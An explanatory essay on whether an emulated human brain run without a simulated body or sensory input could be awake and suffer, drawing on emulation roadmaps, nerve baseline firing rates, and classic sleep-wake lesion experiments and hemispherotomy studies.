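# Sensory deprivation and distress in an emulated human brain

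## What a brain emulation is and why the missing body matters

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to work the way that brain works. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to see its neurons and the synapses through which they signal, build a model from the scan, and run it on a computer. If this worked, the model would have the scanned person's memories and respond to events much as that person would have. Some neuroscientists want to use emulations to test experiments and treatments. Others hope to outlive their bodies as emulations, or expect emulated workers to transform the economy.

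A living brain receives signals from the eyes, ears, skin, lungs and gut throughout its life. A scan of the brain alone does not capture those organs, but an operator could still run an emulation built from that scan, with no simulated body or surroundings. Whether the emulated person would then suffer depends first on what an emulation is.

### Emulation and simulation

The standard definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that its authors subtitled "a roadmap". A simulation, in their usage, reproduces the outward results of a system. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. They give a formal version too. A system has a state x(t), which changes under a rule f as inputs I arrive, and its outputs O depend on the state through a second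 rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own update rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F also matches the first system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

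Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary model might also write "I am frightened" because frightened people write such sentences, whereas an emulation would write it because the modelled fear circuits were active.

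Researchers disagree widely about how detailed an emulation must be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their report, most participants chose a range from networks of individually firing neurons to models that also track the chemicals inside and around each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the necessary level unresolved, but they define a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original.

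### The brain model, the body and the world

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a working emulation as three connected programs. The brain model computes the activity of the brain itself. The body simulator keeps track of a virtual body, and the environment simulator keeps track of the place that body is in. (A robot could replace the virtual body and the virtual place, with software translating between nerve signals and motors.)

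Suppose the emulated person reaches for a cup. Neurons in the motor areas of the brain model fire, and the spikes that would have travelled down the spinal cord leave the model as data. The body simulator turns them into muscle contractions and a new arm position. The environment simulator computes that the fingertips have touched the cup, and returns the pressure, the cold of the china and the changed view. The body simulator converts these into afferent signals, the nerve signals that the skin, muscles and eyes send to the brain. The brain model uses them to compute its next state, and sends out the signals that close the fingers.

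The body also affects the brain chemically, through hormones, nutrients and dissolved gases, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation would have to include some of this. In their formula, I is the input from both the body and the world. The brain model keeps running without the body and world simulators, because its next state depends on its current state as well as on the input.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a basic brain emulation could do without a body, except for whatever input the brain needs to keep functioning in the short term. They considered embodiment and communication important for long-term function, "especially of human mind emulations", and cited a 1966 study of sensory and motor deprivation that reported mental deficits within days. They were concerned with whether the brain would keep working properly and did not ask how the emulation would feel. The workshop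 had deliberately set ethics aside.

### How an emulation could end up without input

If engineers could copy a human brain, they could presumably supply it with a body. The philosopher Mandelbaum (2022) doubts most of the project, but says in *Everything and More* that adding counterparts of perception and movement is far less challenging than copying the brain. So if an emulation ran without sensory input, the cause would be a decision, a fault or inattention. There is no human case to study, so the routes to distress described below are inferences from how the system works.

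A human brain emulation would most likely run without a body during a first test. A model can meet one of the roadmap's success criteria just by producing basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A team can check that with the brain model alone, and would have good engineering reasons to do so before attaching anything else. Researchers have already followed this sequence with the fruit fly. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in 2024, which they tested by switching on its taste neurons and seeing which other neurons responded. The model had no body for about two years. Alex Wissner-Gross, co-founder of the company that later attached one, describes the earlier model in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* as "a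 brain without a body, activation without physics, motor outputs with nowhere to go." The missing body may not matter for a fly, but testers of a human brain model should worry if it wakes, even though that is the result they would be hoping for.

A faulty interface could produce the same condition while every program appeared to be running. The body simulator might crash, or send signals in a form that the brain model could not use. A scan that stopped at the neck would cause a partial version of the problem, because it would miss the control of movement that the spinal cord had learned. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest attaching a generic cord instead. They estimate that adapting to it might take months of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it), during which the simulated body would be "essentially paralysed".

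An operator might also leave out the body to save money. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, argue that designers will trade accuracy against cost as long as computing isn't free. Leaving out the body would probably save more on design work than on computing, at least for the parts whose computing load the roadmap estimates. It estimates that a spinal cord would add almost nothing. Still, someone who wanted an emulation only for its reasoning might see no point in giving it a body.

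Neglect is another risk, because an emulation could not go and look for stimulation if its operators forgot it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, borrows a definition under which one party is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. This closely fits an emulation. Small children are in that position for a few years, but an emulated adult might be in it permanently, and its operators could withhold every sight and sound.

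### Where the field stands in late 2026

Two animals now have models of the whole brain joined to a simulated body, both of them very small.

| Animal | Wiring map | Whole-brain model | Simulated body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Complete | Yes, 302 neurons | Yes; reproduces basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete for adults of both sexes | Yes, over 125,000 neurons | Yes, since March 2026, with a makeshift link to the muscles |
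| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | No; models of particular circuits | Yes, for responses to moving scenery |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex | No; models of pieces of cortex | None joined to a whole brain |
| Human | A cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | No; human-sized networks of simplified neurons | None joined to a whole brain |

Most of the preceding account comes from a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, which predates the fly's virtual body. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the 2024 brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body, which now walks, grooms and feeds in a virtual arena. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the claim in the founders' terms. The company's own post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly presents a work in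 progress. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the original scan covered only the brain, so the team could not trace the real motor neurons and instead linked brain signals to ready-made movement patterns. The model also lacks plasticity, meaning its connections cannot change with experience, so it forms no long-term memories.

Lifelike movement proves very little, on the evidence of Tuthill and colleagues (2026) in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked like a real fly but was biologically meaningless. After the recent release of a map of the male fly's entire central nervous system, amateurs produced a wave of demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games and traded cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026),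 in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find and reports that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have not managed to emulate its brain activity. The same article puts a complete map of the mouse brain 10 to 15 years away. In humans, the mapped cubic millimetre is less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Supercomputers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but these simulations do not contain any person's wiring, so they are not emulations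 of a person at any level of accuracy. In 2014 Sandberg put even odds on whole brain emulation arriving by 2064, and nothing built since suggests that a human emulation is close.

### Whether an emulation could be conscious

Any worry that an emulation might suffer assumes that an accurate one could feel something. Tyler Bancroft defended this assumption in 2013, in an argument Chomanski quotes. His argument begins with the view, generally held by neuroscientists, that consciousness is a property or product of the brain. Brain cells obey physical laws, mathematics can describe them to any precision, and computers can solve the mathematics. A computer could therefore reproduce the activity of a conscious brain, and we have to consider that it might be conscious too. The last step has a gap, because reproducing the activity is enough only if consciousness depends on the pattern of activity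 and not on the material that carries it.

Mandelbaum compares three theories of consciousness. The first says a mental state is conscious when another mental state is about it. The second says it is conscious when many other processes, such as speech and reasoning, can draw on it. Both describe relations between states, which software can reproduce. The third, which he takes from the philosopher Ned Block, ties consciousness to the specific biological machinery of neurons, including the interplay of electrical and chemical signals. Part of Block's evidence is an experiment in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows. If the experimenter then picks a row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. If asked for all twelve letters, they can still name only three or four. Block infers that they consciously saw more than they could report, which is a problem for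 any theory that equates being conscious with being available for report. If the biological theory is right, no emulation on an ordinary computer would feel anything, however exact. Mandelbaum claims only that this theory is still a serious possibility.

His other objection is that a wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other substances that change how neurons behave without changing which neurons connect. In the worm, these substances can affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm or excited while the wiring stays the same, so an upload made from wiring alone might lack moods and motives. This is a strong argument against running a bare wiring diagram, but a much weaker one against emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom define it, since they call modelling these substances "probably crucial". A model that left them out would have the wrong update rule and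 so would not be an accurate emulation. Early, incomplete models could still differ from people in the systems that govern fear and calm, which could make them either more fearful or calmer than a person would be.

No test will soon settle whether an emulation is conscious. In the McGovern Institute article, the researcher Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness to a machine could be possible. Caitlin Lienkaemper, another researcher, grants that a detailed simulation might in principle be conscious, but points out that no theory of consciousness is good enough to make any measurement of it trustworthy.

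Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a rule for acting under this uncertainty. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports that the safest course, under this rule, is to assume that an emulation may have whatever mental properties its original had, and to treat it as the original would deserve. An emulated mouse would get the same consideration as a mouse, and an emulated human the same as a human. The rule leaves open whether emulations are conscious and how probable that is. It is justified by the fact that needless care for an unfeeling program wastes money and delays research, while failing to care for one that can feel could mean torturing someone. The rule seems the right default for a human emulation with nothing connected to it, and it makes evidence about people deprived of sensory input the natural place to start. It helps less when two precautions conflict,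 or when an incomplete model has no clear original for comparison.

### What counts as suffering

Suffering here means an unpleasant felt state that someone experiences as their own, wants to end and cannot end. This definition follows the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's account, as summarised in *The problem of artificial suffering*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dread, loneliness or unbearable boredom would qualify, even without pain. An emulation whose reasoning broke down for lack of input, but who did not mind, would be harmed without suffering in this sense.

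The definition also leaves out behaviour. People in distress usually show it: they cry out, struggle or sweat, and their hearts race. But these signs and the feeling can occur separately. A video game character can scream without feeling anything, and the diary model can produce convincing pleas. Distress without outward signs is more troubling here, because all of an emulation's outward signs pass through the body simulator. With nothing connected, an emulation in terror would look the same from outside as one that felt nothing. Neither would speak or move, and an observer would see only a process running normally on a server.

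## What the brain model receives when nothing is connected

The update rule in Sandberg and Bostrom's formula needs a value for the input I at every step of the run, even when no body simulator supplies one. If the programmer doesn't deliberately choose a value, the program will still use one, most likely zero. That value could put the emulated person in something like a dark room, or in a state that no living person has experienced.

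### Four settings for a nerve

For each nerve fibre that enters the brain model, a programmer has four obvious options: no firing, baseline firing, random noise, or the last value held constant.

A fibre that never fires resembles a cut nerve or one blocked by a local anaesthetic. Researchers produce this condition in animals' eyes with tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops nerve cells from firing. One injection silences the retina's output for about 48 hours, according to *Human deprivation amblyopia*.

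Baseline firing is a sensory nerve's activity when nothing is stimulating it. A person with healthy senses sitting in a dark, quiet room receives little more than baseline firing, at least from the eyes and ears.

Random noise consists of spikes at random times, at an average rate the programmer chooses. A closed eye produces something similar. *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* reports that closing or patching an eye barely changes the overall activity of the cells that form the optic nerve, but replaces the patterns in that activity with noise. In young animals, this noise quickly weakens the eye's connections to the visual cortex, whereas silencing the retina for a similar time preserves them. An adult emulation might not react the same way, but this is a reason not to assume that noise is gentler than silence.

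Freezing each input at its last value has no close biological counterpart. If the model stores each fibre's firing rate, a frozen value is like a stimulus that never changes. For a model that computes individual spikes, Sandberg and Bostrom assume a thousand steps per simulated second, so a fibre averaging 50 spikes a second fires in about one step out of twenty. Freezing the input at one step would silence roughly nineteen such fibres in twenty and make the rest fire a thousand times a second, a rate no real sensory fibre sustains. A freeze would more likely follow a crash than a decision. It could not happen at the start of a first run, because a scan of preserved tissue records the brain's structure and not its activity.

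The options also depend on how much of the nervous system the model includes. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, point out that an emulation could include the retina and spinal cord, or even the nerves beyond them. An accurate retina would generate its own baseline firing, so an emulation with simulated retinas and no light would receive the signals that a brain normally receives in darkness. If the model begins at the optic nerve, a programmer has to supply those signals.

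### Sight

In darkness, the eye still sends the brain a pattern of firing. Some cells in the optic nerve, called On cells, fire more when light increases, while others, called Off cells, fire less. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila, 2017) reviews recordings from the primate cells that probably detect the faintest lights. In the dark, the On cells fire less than once every two seconds and the Off cells about 20 times a second. A faint flash causes a brief gap in the Off cells' firing.

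If the optic nerve were completely silent, the On cells would behave as they do in the dark, and the Off cells as they would during a flash that never ended. No ordinary scene produces that combination. Nobody knows what an emulation would see under those conditions, if anything.

The rates vary between studies. Takeshita and colleagues note that On cells in anaesthetised cats fire much more in the dark than those in isolated primate retinas, but do not settle why. In mice, *Rhythmic Ganglion Cell Activity in Bleached and Blind Adult Mouse Retinas* reports an average of 13 spikes a second, with similar rates in On and Off cells. Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018), in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve*, found that the optic nerve's underlying firing rate rises with ambient light, so a programmer would also need to choose a light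 level. But in all these recordings, the optic nerve as a whole keeps firing in the dark.

Closing an eye and silencing the retina also have different effects deeper in the brain. Self, Vilela-Filho and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of eye closure on the spiking activity*, recorded from the visual thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, in two people having electrodes implanted for epilepsy. One cell fired 58 times a second with both eyes open and 45 times a second when the patient shut the eye that drove it. Two others fired faster when the eye that drove them was closed. Silencing both retinas in developing rodents had a much larger effect. *An excitatory cortical feedback loop gates retinal wave transmission in rodent thalamus* reports that firing fell by 87% in the visual thalamus and 67% in the visual cortex. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in species, age and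 whether one or both eyes were affected, but it suggests that the effects of closing one's eyes are a poor guide to the effects of losing the optic nerve's signals.

### Hearing

The auditory nerve is more active than the optic nerve when there is nothing to detect. *Salicylate decreases the spontaneous firing rate of guinea pig auditory nerve fibres* pools data from 512 fibres, which fired between 0 and 160 times a second without sound, with a median of 53. Human rates are virtually unknown, according to *Noise-Induced Hearing Loss in Gerbil*. One simulation of the human ear in *Models optimized for real-world tasks* uses 32,000 fibres per ear. If those fired at the guinea pig's median rate, each ear would send the brain about 1.7 million spikes a second in silence.

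Setting all the auditory nerve fibres to zero would be more like deafness from a severed nerve than like quiet. *Animal models of spontaneous activity in the healthy and impaired auditory system* reviews recordings from cats in which the gaps between spikes in a resting auditory nerve are close to random. Random spikes at the right average rate for each fibre would therefore imitate a quiet room fairly well.

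### Balance

Each inner ear has three semicircular canals that sense rotation and two otolith organs that sense gravity and straight-line acceleration. Kwan, Forbes and colleagues (2019), in *Neural substrates, dynamics and thresholds of galvanic vestibular stimulation*, measured the firing of nerve fibres from these organs in macaques when there was no motion to detect. Regular canal fibres averaged 111 spikes a second and irregular ones 96. Regular and irregular otolith fibres averaged 79 and 62, respectively. Because the regular fibres fire at nearly even intervals, randomly timed spikes would imitate their baseline poorly even at the correct average rate.

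Because the baseline is high, firing can fall as well as rise. When the head turns right, firing increases in the right horizontal canal's nerve and decreases in the left one's, and the sensation of turning depends on the difference. If the left inner ear fails, the right one keeps firing at its normal rate. *The Video Head Impulse Test* explains that the resulting imbalance in the brainstem is equivalent to the one a real turn to the right would cause. The patient's eyes drift to the left and the room seems to spin.

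A faulty interface could make an emulation feel that it is spinning by setting the balance fibres from one ear to zero and leaving the other ear's at baseline. The difference would be around 100 spikes a second per fibre, and no head movement could correct it. A frozen signal could be just as bad if the simulated head was turning when the data stopped. Setting both ears to zero should not cause spinning, because there would be no difference between them. People who have lost balance function in both inner ears mainly have trouble keeping their balance and seeing clearly while they walk.

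Living brains can get used to an artificial baseline signal. In *Artificial Balance*, Perez Fornos, Guinand and colleagues (2014) gave three patients an implant that stimulated the balance nerve on one side. Before any testing, they ran it at a constant strength for 30 minutes so that vertigo and involuntary eye movements would disappear. *The Vestibular Implant Input Interacts with Residual Natural Function* reports that switching on an implant seldom causes major discomfort and that the eye movements stop within minutes. An emulation that could adapt as these patients did might also recover from unequal signals, but an early model with fixed connections, like the current fly model, might not, and its vertigo could last for the whole run.

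### Touch, limb position and pain

The engineering proposals specify what a body simulator should send on these channels, but give no resting rates. Sandberg and Bostrom describe touch as depending on the forces on the skin and how they change, and think a realistic simulation may need updating thousands of times a second. Someone lying still on a bed feels little because little is changing, but their skin is still touching the sheets, and they would stop feeling the bed altogether if their touch nerves went silent.

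The sense of limb position comes from sensors that respond to stretch in muscles and tendons. Every posture stretches some of them, so complete silence from these sensors would not match any posture. Random noise on the same inputs would signal limbs with no consistent position.

Pain seems to be the only sense for which zero is the natural resting value. Sandberg and Bostrom would activate simulated pain receptors only when a force or temperature was excessive, and they suggest leaving out the pain of inflammation. An emulation with no pain input might still feel pain, since amputees can feel pain in a limb that no longer exists. But random noise on the pain fibres would be much worse, because it could hurt the emulation continually, with no injury to treat.

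### Breathing and heartbeat

Stretch sensors in the lungs fire as the lungs fill, and pressure sensors in the large arteries fire with each pulse. A living body is always stimulating these nerves, so "baseline" is a misleading word for them. Their normal resting signal follows the rhythms of breathing and heartbeat, and a programmer could supply it only by simulating both.

Zero is a particularly bad default for signals from the lungs and blood vessels. A silent lung nerve would indicate that the lungs never fill, and a silent pressure nerve would indicate that blood pressure has collapsed. In a living person, the brainstem responds to falling pressure by speeding up the heart and tightening the blood vessels. A disconnected emulation might keep sending the same commands, since no heart would respond and the pressure signal would never recover. Freezing the lung signal at a fixed value instead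 could leave the emulation stuck halfway through a breath.

### Blood gases, glucose and hormones

The brain model also needs values for the chemical signals that a brain receives through the blood. These include hormones, nutrients and dissolved gases, and Sandberg and Bostrom add salinity and possibly immune signals. People don't notice most of these signals unless they affect a region such as the hypothalamus, which produces hunger and thirst.

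Linssen and Lemmens say that an emulation needs no oxygen or nutrients to sustain it, which is true of the computer, but the brain model may still need values for them. If its equations include the effect of oxygen on neurons, they need an oxygen level, and setting it to zero would simulate suffocation. Setting glucose to zero would simulate a fatal lack of sugar. The program would keep running, and would compute the brain's response to these conditions as accurately as it computed anything else. Carbon dioxide also needs a sensible value, since too much of it causes air hunger, the distressing feeling of not getting enough air. Blood gases affect the brain directly, but sensors in the neck arteries also signal low oxygen through a nerve, so the model could receive a false alarm from that nerve even if its blood values were correct.

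A simpler model might have no chemical variables. Its builders would still have estimated how neurons fire from tissue with particular levels of glucose, oxygen and hormones, so the model's constants would make its neurons fire as if those levels never changed.

Normal resting values seem the obvious choice, and providing them should take little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of small molecules in the human body at 2,000 to 2,500 and say that most of their levels change over seconds or longer. Simple medical models already simulate blood oxygen accurately. Sandberg told Gizmodo that the hard part is working out what controls the production of these substances. He also thought that permanently ideal values might feel different from ordinary life. Glucose would not peak after meals, and adenosine, which makes people tired, would not build up. Copying the scanned person's own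 hormone levels would be a further problem, because many of those people will have died shortly before preservation, and it would be terrible to hold their stress hormones constant at the levels present then.

### How human conditions compare

Several human conditions look like disconnection from the outside. A person in a flotation tank lies in the dark on salt water at skin temperature. Complete paralysis here means being awake on a ventilator while a drug blocks every voluntary muscle. The spinal injury in the table is a complete break high in the neck.

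| Condition | Sight and hearing | Touch, limb position and pain | Balance | Breathing and heartbeat | Blood chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, quiet room | Light and sound removed; nerves near baseline | Kept | Kept | Kept | Normal |
| Flotation tank | Light and sound removed; nerves near baseline | Touch and posture signals much reduced | Kept, including gravity | Kept | Normal |
| Complete paralysis | Kept, but the eyes cannot move | Kept, except sensations caused by moving | Kept | Kept; the ventilator sets the breathing | Near normal if well managed |
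| High spinal cord injury | Kept | Lost below the neck | Kept | Partly kept | Near normal if well managed |
| Disconnected emulation | Set by the programmer; may be silent | Set by the programmer; may be silent | Set by the programmer; may be silent | Set by the programmer; may be silent | Set by the programmer or built into the model |

An isolation room or flotation tank reduces what there is to sense but leaves the nerves working. Paralysis mainly removes the brain's control over the body. Of these conditions, only spinal cord injury cuts off a large share of the signals the body sends to the brain, and the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, still carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem.

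Patients have lost many of the nerve channels one at a time, through blindness, deafness, failure of both inner ears, or a heart transplant, which cuts the nerves to the heart. No human study has removed all of these signals together from someone who was awake. Nor has any removed the blood's chemical influence, because a living brain loses consciousness within seconds without oxygen. Experiments on isolated volunteers are therefore most relevant to an emulation with baseline firing, simulated breathing and heartbeat, and normal chemistry, and much less relevant to one with every input set to zero.

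## Whether a brain without input would be awake

A person in deep, dreamless sleep does not suffer, and the same should hold for an emulation. A disconnected emulation would therefore need little protection if brains fell asleep when their input stopped. Many physiologists once believed they did, and the experiments that changed their minds are still the best evidence on whether a disconnected emulation would be awake.

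### Strümpell's patient

In the nineteenth century the German physician Adolf Strümpell described a patient who had lost the sense of touch all over his body. The patient reportedly fell asleep as soon as someone covered his eyes and ears. Textbooks repeated the story as evidence that people sleep because stimulation stops.

This case is poor evidence. Nobody could record the patient's brain activity, and later physicians attributed his condition to hysteria, a diagnosis for symptoms with a psychological cause. If they were right, his nerves may have been working normally, and he may have slept only because he expected to.

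The theory also fitted badly with encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic disease that appeared during the First World War. Some patients slept for weeks or months, although doctors could usually rouse them. According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (2022), the neurologist Constantin von Economo found damage at the back of the hypothalamus in patients who slept too much, and at the front in those who could not sleep. This suggested that the brain had its own mechanisms for sleeping and waking.

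### Bremer's isolated forebrain

Frédéric Bremer, a physiologist in Brussels, gave the lost-input theory much better support in 1935. He used the electroencephalogram, or EEG, which records the combined electrical activity of large numbers of neurons. The EEG shows small, fast waves in an alert animal. The waves become large and slow in deep sleep, about one a second, because neurons across the cortex repeatedly stop firing at the same time.

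The brainstem connects the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. Its parts, from the bottom up, are the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. In some cats, Bremer cut where the medulla meets the spinal cord. This paralysed the body and removed all the sensation that the cord carries, but the cats' eyes and EEG still showed normal periods of sleep and waking. In others, he cut through the midbrain, which isolated the forebrain (the cortex, thalamus, hypothalamus and neighbouring structures). These cats seemed permanently asleep or in a coma.

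Bremer concluded that the brain needs incoming sensory signals to stay awake. He thought the lower cut had spared enough nerves from the head to provide them. The isolated forebrain still received signals from the eyes and nose. *Frédéric Bremer 1892-1982* (Jasper, 1982) adds hearing, though a complete cut at that level should sever the path from the ears.

His conclusion was reasonable, but the midbrain cut blocked most of the sensory signals and also separated the forebrain from nearly all of the brainstem. If the brainstem itself kept the forebrain awake, the cut would have had the same effect on the cats.

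### An arousal system in the brainstem

Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found evidence of such a system in 1949, partly by accident. According to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, they meant to stimulate a bundle of fibres from the cerebellum in anaesthetised cats to study its effect on movement. The fibres ran through the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the core of the brainstem, and the current reached those neurons too. The cats' EEG had shown the large, slow waves of anaesthesia, but during stimulation it switched to the fast pattern of an alert animal over the whole cortex. With stronger currents, it stayed that way after the stimulation stopped.

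Moruzzi and Magoun then destroyed parts of the midbrain to find out which route the effect took. Damage to the central core abolished the effect, while damage to the sides and underside did not. They inferred that they were not simply stimulating the main sensory pathways, and named the route the ascending reticular activating system. In the same year, Donald Lindsley and colleagues reported that destroying the core of the midbrain in cats produced the EEG of coma, while destroying the outer parts did not. Ling and Foulks, in *A Suitable Preparation for Pharmacological Analysis of EEG "Activation"*, also describe lasting sleep-like behaviour after midbrain damage that spares the main sensory tracts. So an animal can lose wakefulness while those tracts are intact.

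The stimulation experiment is weaker evidence than the damage experiments. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* points out that Moruzzi and Magoun's current pulsed 50 to 300 times a second, far faster than most brainstem neurons fire. It adds that stimulating many other places, including nerves in the body, also wakes an animal. Their experiment showed that the brainstem can wake the cortex, but it did not show whether the brainstem could keep the cortex awake with little sensory input.

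### Cats cut through the middle of the pons

Later experimenters moved the cut up and down the brainstem. In 1955 Rossi and Zirondoli found that cats stayed awake if the cut ran just behind the trigeminal nerves but became comatose if it ran just in front of them. These nerves carry sensation from the face and join the brainstem at the pons. Rossi and Zirondoli suggested that signals from the face kept the brain awake, which would have made a version of Bremer's theory correct.

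Batini and colleagues tested this in 1958 and 1959 by tilting the cut so that it still separated the trigeminal nerves from the forebrain but left more of the upper pons attached. The cats did not become comatose until the experimenters made a second cut further forward. Batini's group concluded that a small amount of tissue in the upper pons maintains wakefulness, and that signals from the face are not required.

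Batini's cats had lost touch, pain, hearing, balance and the nerve signals from the heart and lungs. Bremer's midbrain cut left at least as much sensory input as Batini's cut did, since both groups of cats could still receive signals from the eyes and nose. Lost input therefore can't explain why Bremer's cats slept and Batini's did not.

Zernicki (1971), in *Pretrigeminal Cat as an Instrument for Cerebral Investigations*, reports that the isolated part of the brain is continuously awake on the day of the operation and alternates between waking and sleep on later days. The cats also kept many of their mental abilities. They could fix their eyes on things above or below them, and learned to respond to one visual signal but not another. Zernicki recommended them for vision research because an experimenter could clamp the head without pain reaching the forebrain. He did not discuss whether the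 cats might be frightened. Jouvet (1961), in *Telencephalic and rhombencephalic sleep in the cat*, made a slanting cut at the lower edge of the pons and saw a similar mixture of brain activity, with fast activity much of the time and slow waves about 40% of the time.

This is the most worrying result in the dispute for a disconnected emulation. However, the cats could see and smell, and their blood still supplied the brain with oxygen and hormones. The experiment therefore shows that a brain can be awake with much less input than normal, but doesn't show that it can be awake with none.

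Even after the midbrain cut, the forebrain can apparently come to wake on its own, given time. Jouvet found continuous slow waves and spindles (short bursts of faster waves typical of sleep) in front of such a cut. But other researchers kept cats alive for about a month after the operation, and in some of them the fast EEG and a daily rhythm gradually returned. Villablanca (2001), in *Sleep-waking states develop independently in the isolated forebrain and brain stem*, made the cut in kittens between 9 and 27 days old and found that each separated part developed its own states of sleep and waking.

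### Human cortex disconnected by surgery

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by disconnecting the diseased part of the cortex, an operation called hemispherotomy. They cut its links to the brainstem, the thalamus and the opposite hemisphere, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. The child's other hemisphere still supports ordinary waking life. The disconnected cortex receives no sensory signals, except sometimes from the nose, and controls no muscles, so no behaviour could reveal whether it feels anything.

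In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini argued that cortex disconnected by surgery might be an "island of awareness", with experiences that nobody outside could detect. Dreams show that a brain can generate experience with little input from the senses. People can remain conscious after a whole hemisphere is removed, so one hemisphere is enough for consciousness. The disconnected cortex also developed in a person with a body and experience of the world, unlike the small clumps of brain tissue grown in laboratories. None of this proves that the cortex is conscious after surgery, but it does mean that a lack of speech or movement is not evidence against it.

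Two earlier brain-scanning studies found networks of regions in the disconnected hemisphere whose activity still rose and fell together, including a network that is active when people daydream. The same networks can persist in coma and under anaesthesia, so their survival is only weak evidence that the hemisphere was awake.

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2025) compared EEG recordings from ten children before and after surgery. Seven children had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had a large region at the back and side of one disconnected. The children were awake during the recordings, and the later recordings were made about 7 to 35 months after the operation.

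In all ten, slow waves in the disconnected cortex became stronger, and the power of its EEG fell more steeply from slow waves to fast ones. A steeper fall usually goes with reduced consciousness. Compared with 44 healthy children who had napped during a recording, the disconnected cortex was between moderately deep and deep sleep, while the opposite hemisphere matched wakefulness. The disconnected cortex had no spindles, which depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of natural sleep.

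Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. That seems fair, but the recordings do not settle the question. When researchers wake people from sleep without rapid eye movements, 12% to 45% of reports describe a definite dream, depending on the study. Even in the deepest stage, only about 70% of reports are of no experience. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. The disconnected cortex was also diseased before the operation, and electrodes on the scalp could miss a small area with a waking pattern.

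The study is weaker evidence about emulations than it might seem, because hemispherotomy removes both sensory input and the brainstem's arousing signals, as Bremer's midbrain cut did. The opposite hemisphere lost all its connections with the disconnected one but showed no significant slowing, which suggests that the disconnected hemisphere slowed because it lost signals from below the cortex. The recordings are therefore evidence against islands of awareness in cortex that has lost its arousal system, whereas an emulation of a whole brain would still have that system.

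### What would decide the emulation's state

The state of a disconnected emulation would depend first on how much of the brain its builders had modelled.

| Parts in the model | Closest living case | Likely state without input |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex alone | Human cortex after hemispherotomy | Continuous slow waves, with little or no experience |
| Whole forebrain, no brainstem | Cat cut through the midbrain | Sleep-like at first; waking might return after weeks of subjective time if connections can change |
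| Whole brain, including the brainstem | Cat cut through the middle of the pons | Awake at first, then alternating between waking and sleep |

By the usual definition, a whole brain emulation belongs in the last row, so wakefulness is the outcome to plan for. It is not certain, partly because the emulation could also lack sight, smell and normal blood chemistry. An error in the upper brainstem could also prevent it. This is the only place in the nervous system where one small injury can cause coma, and researchers still don't know which of its neurons are necessary for wakefulness. An emulation that is accurate almost everywhere could therefore remain comatose because of an error in a few cubic millimetres.

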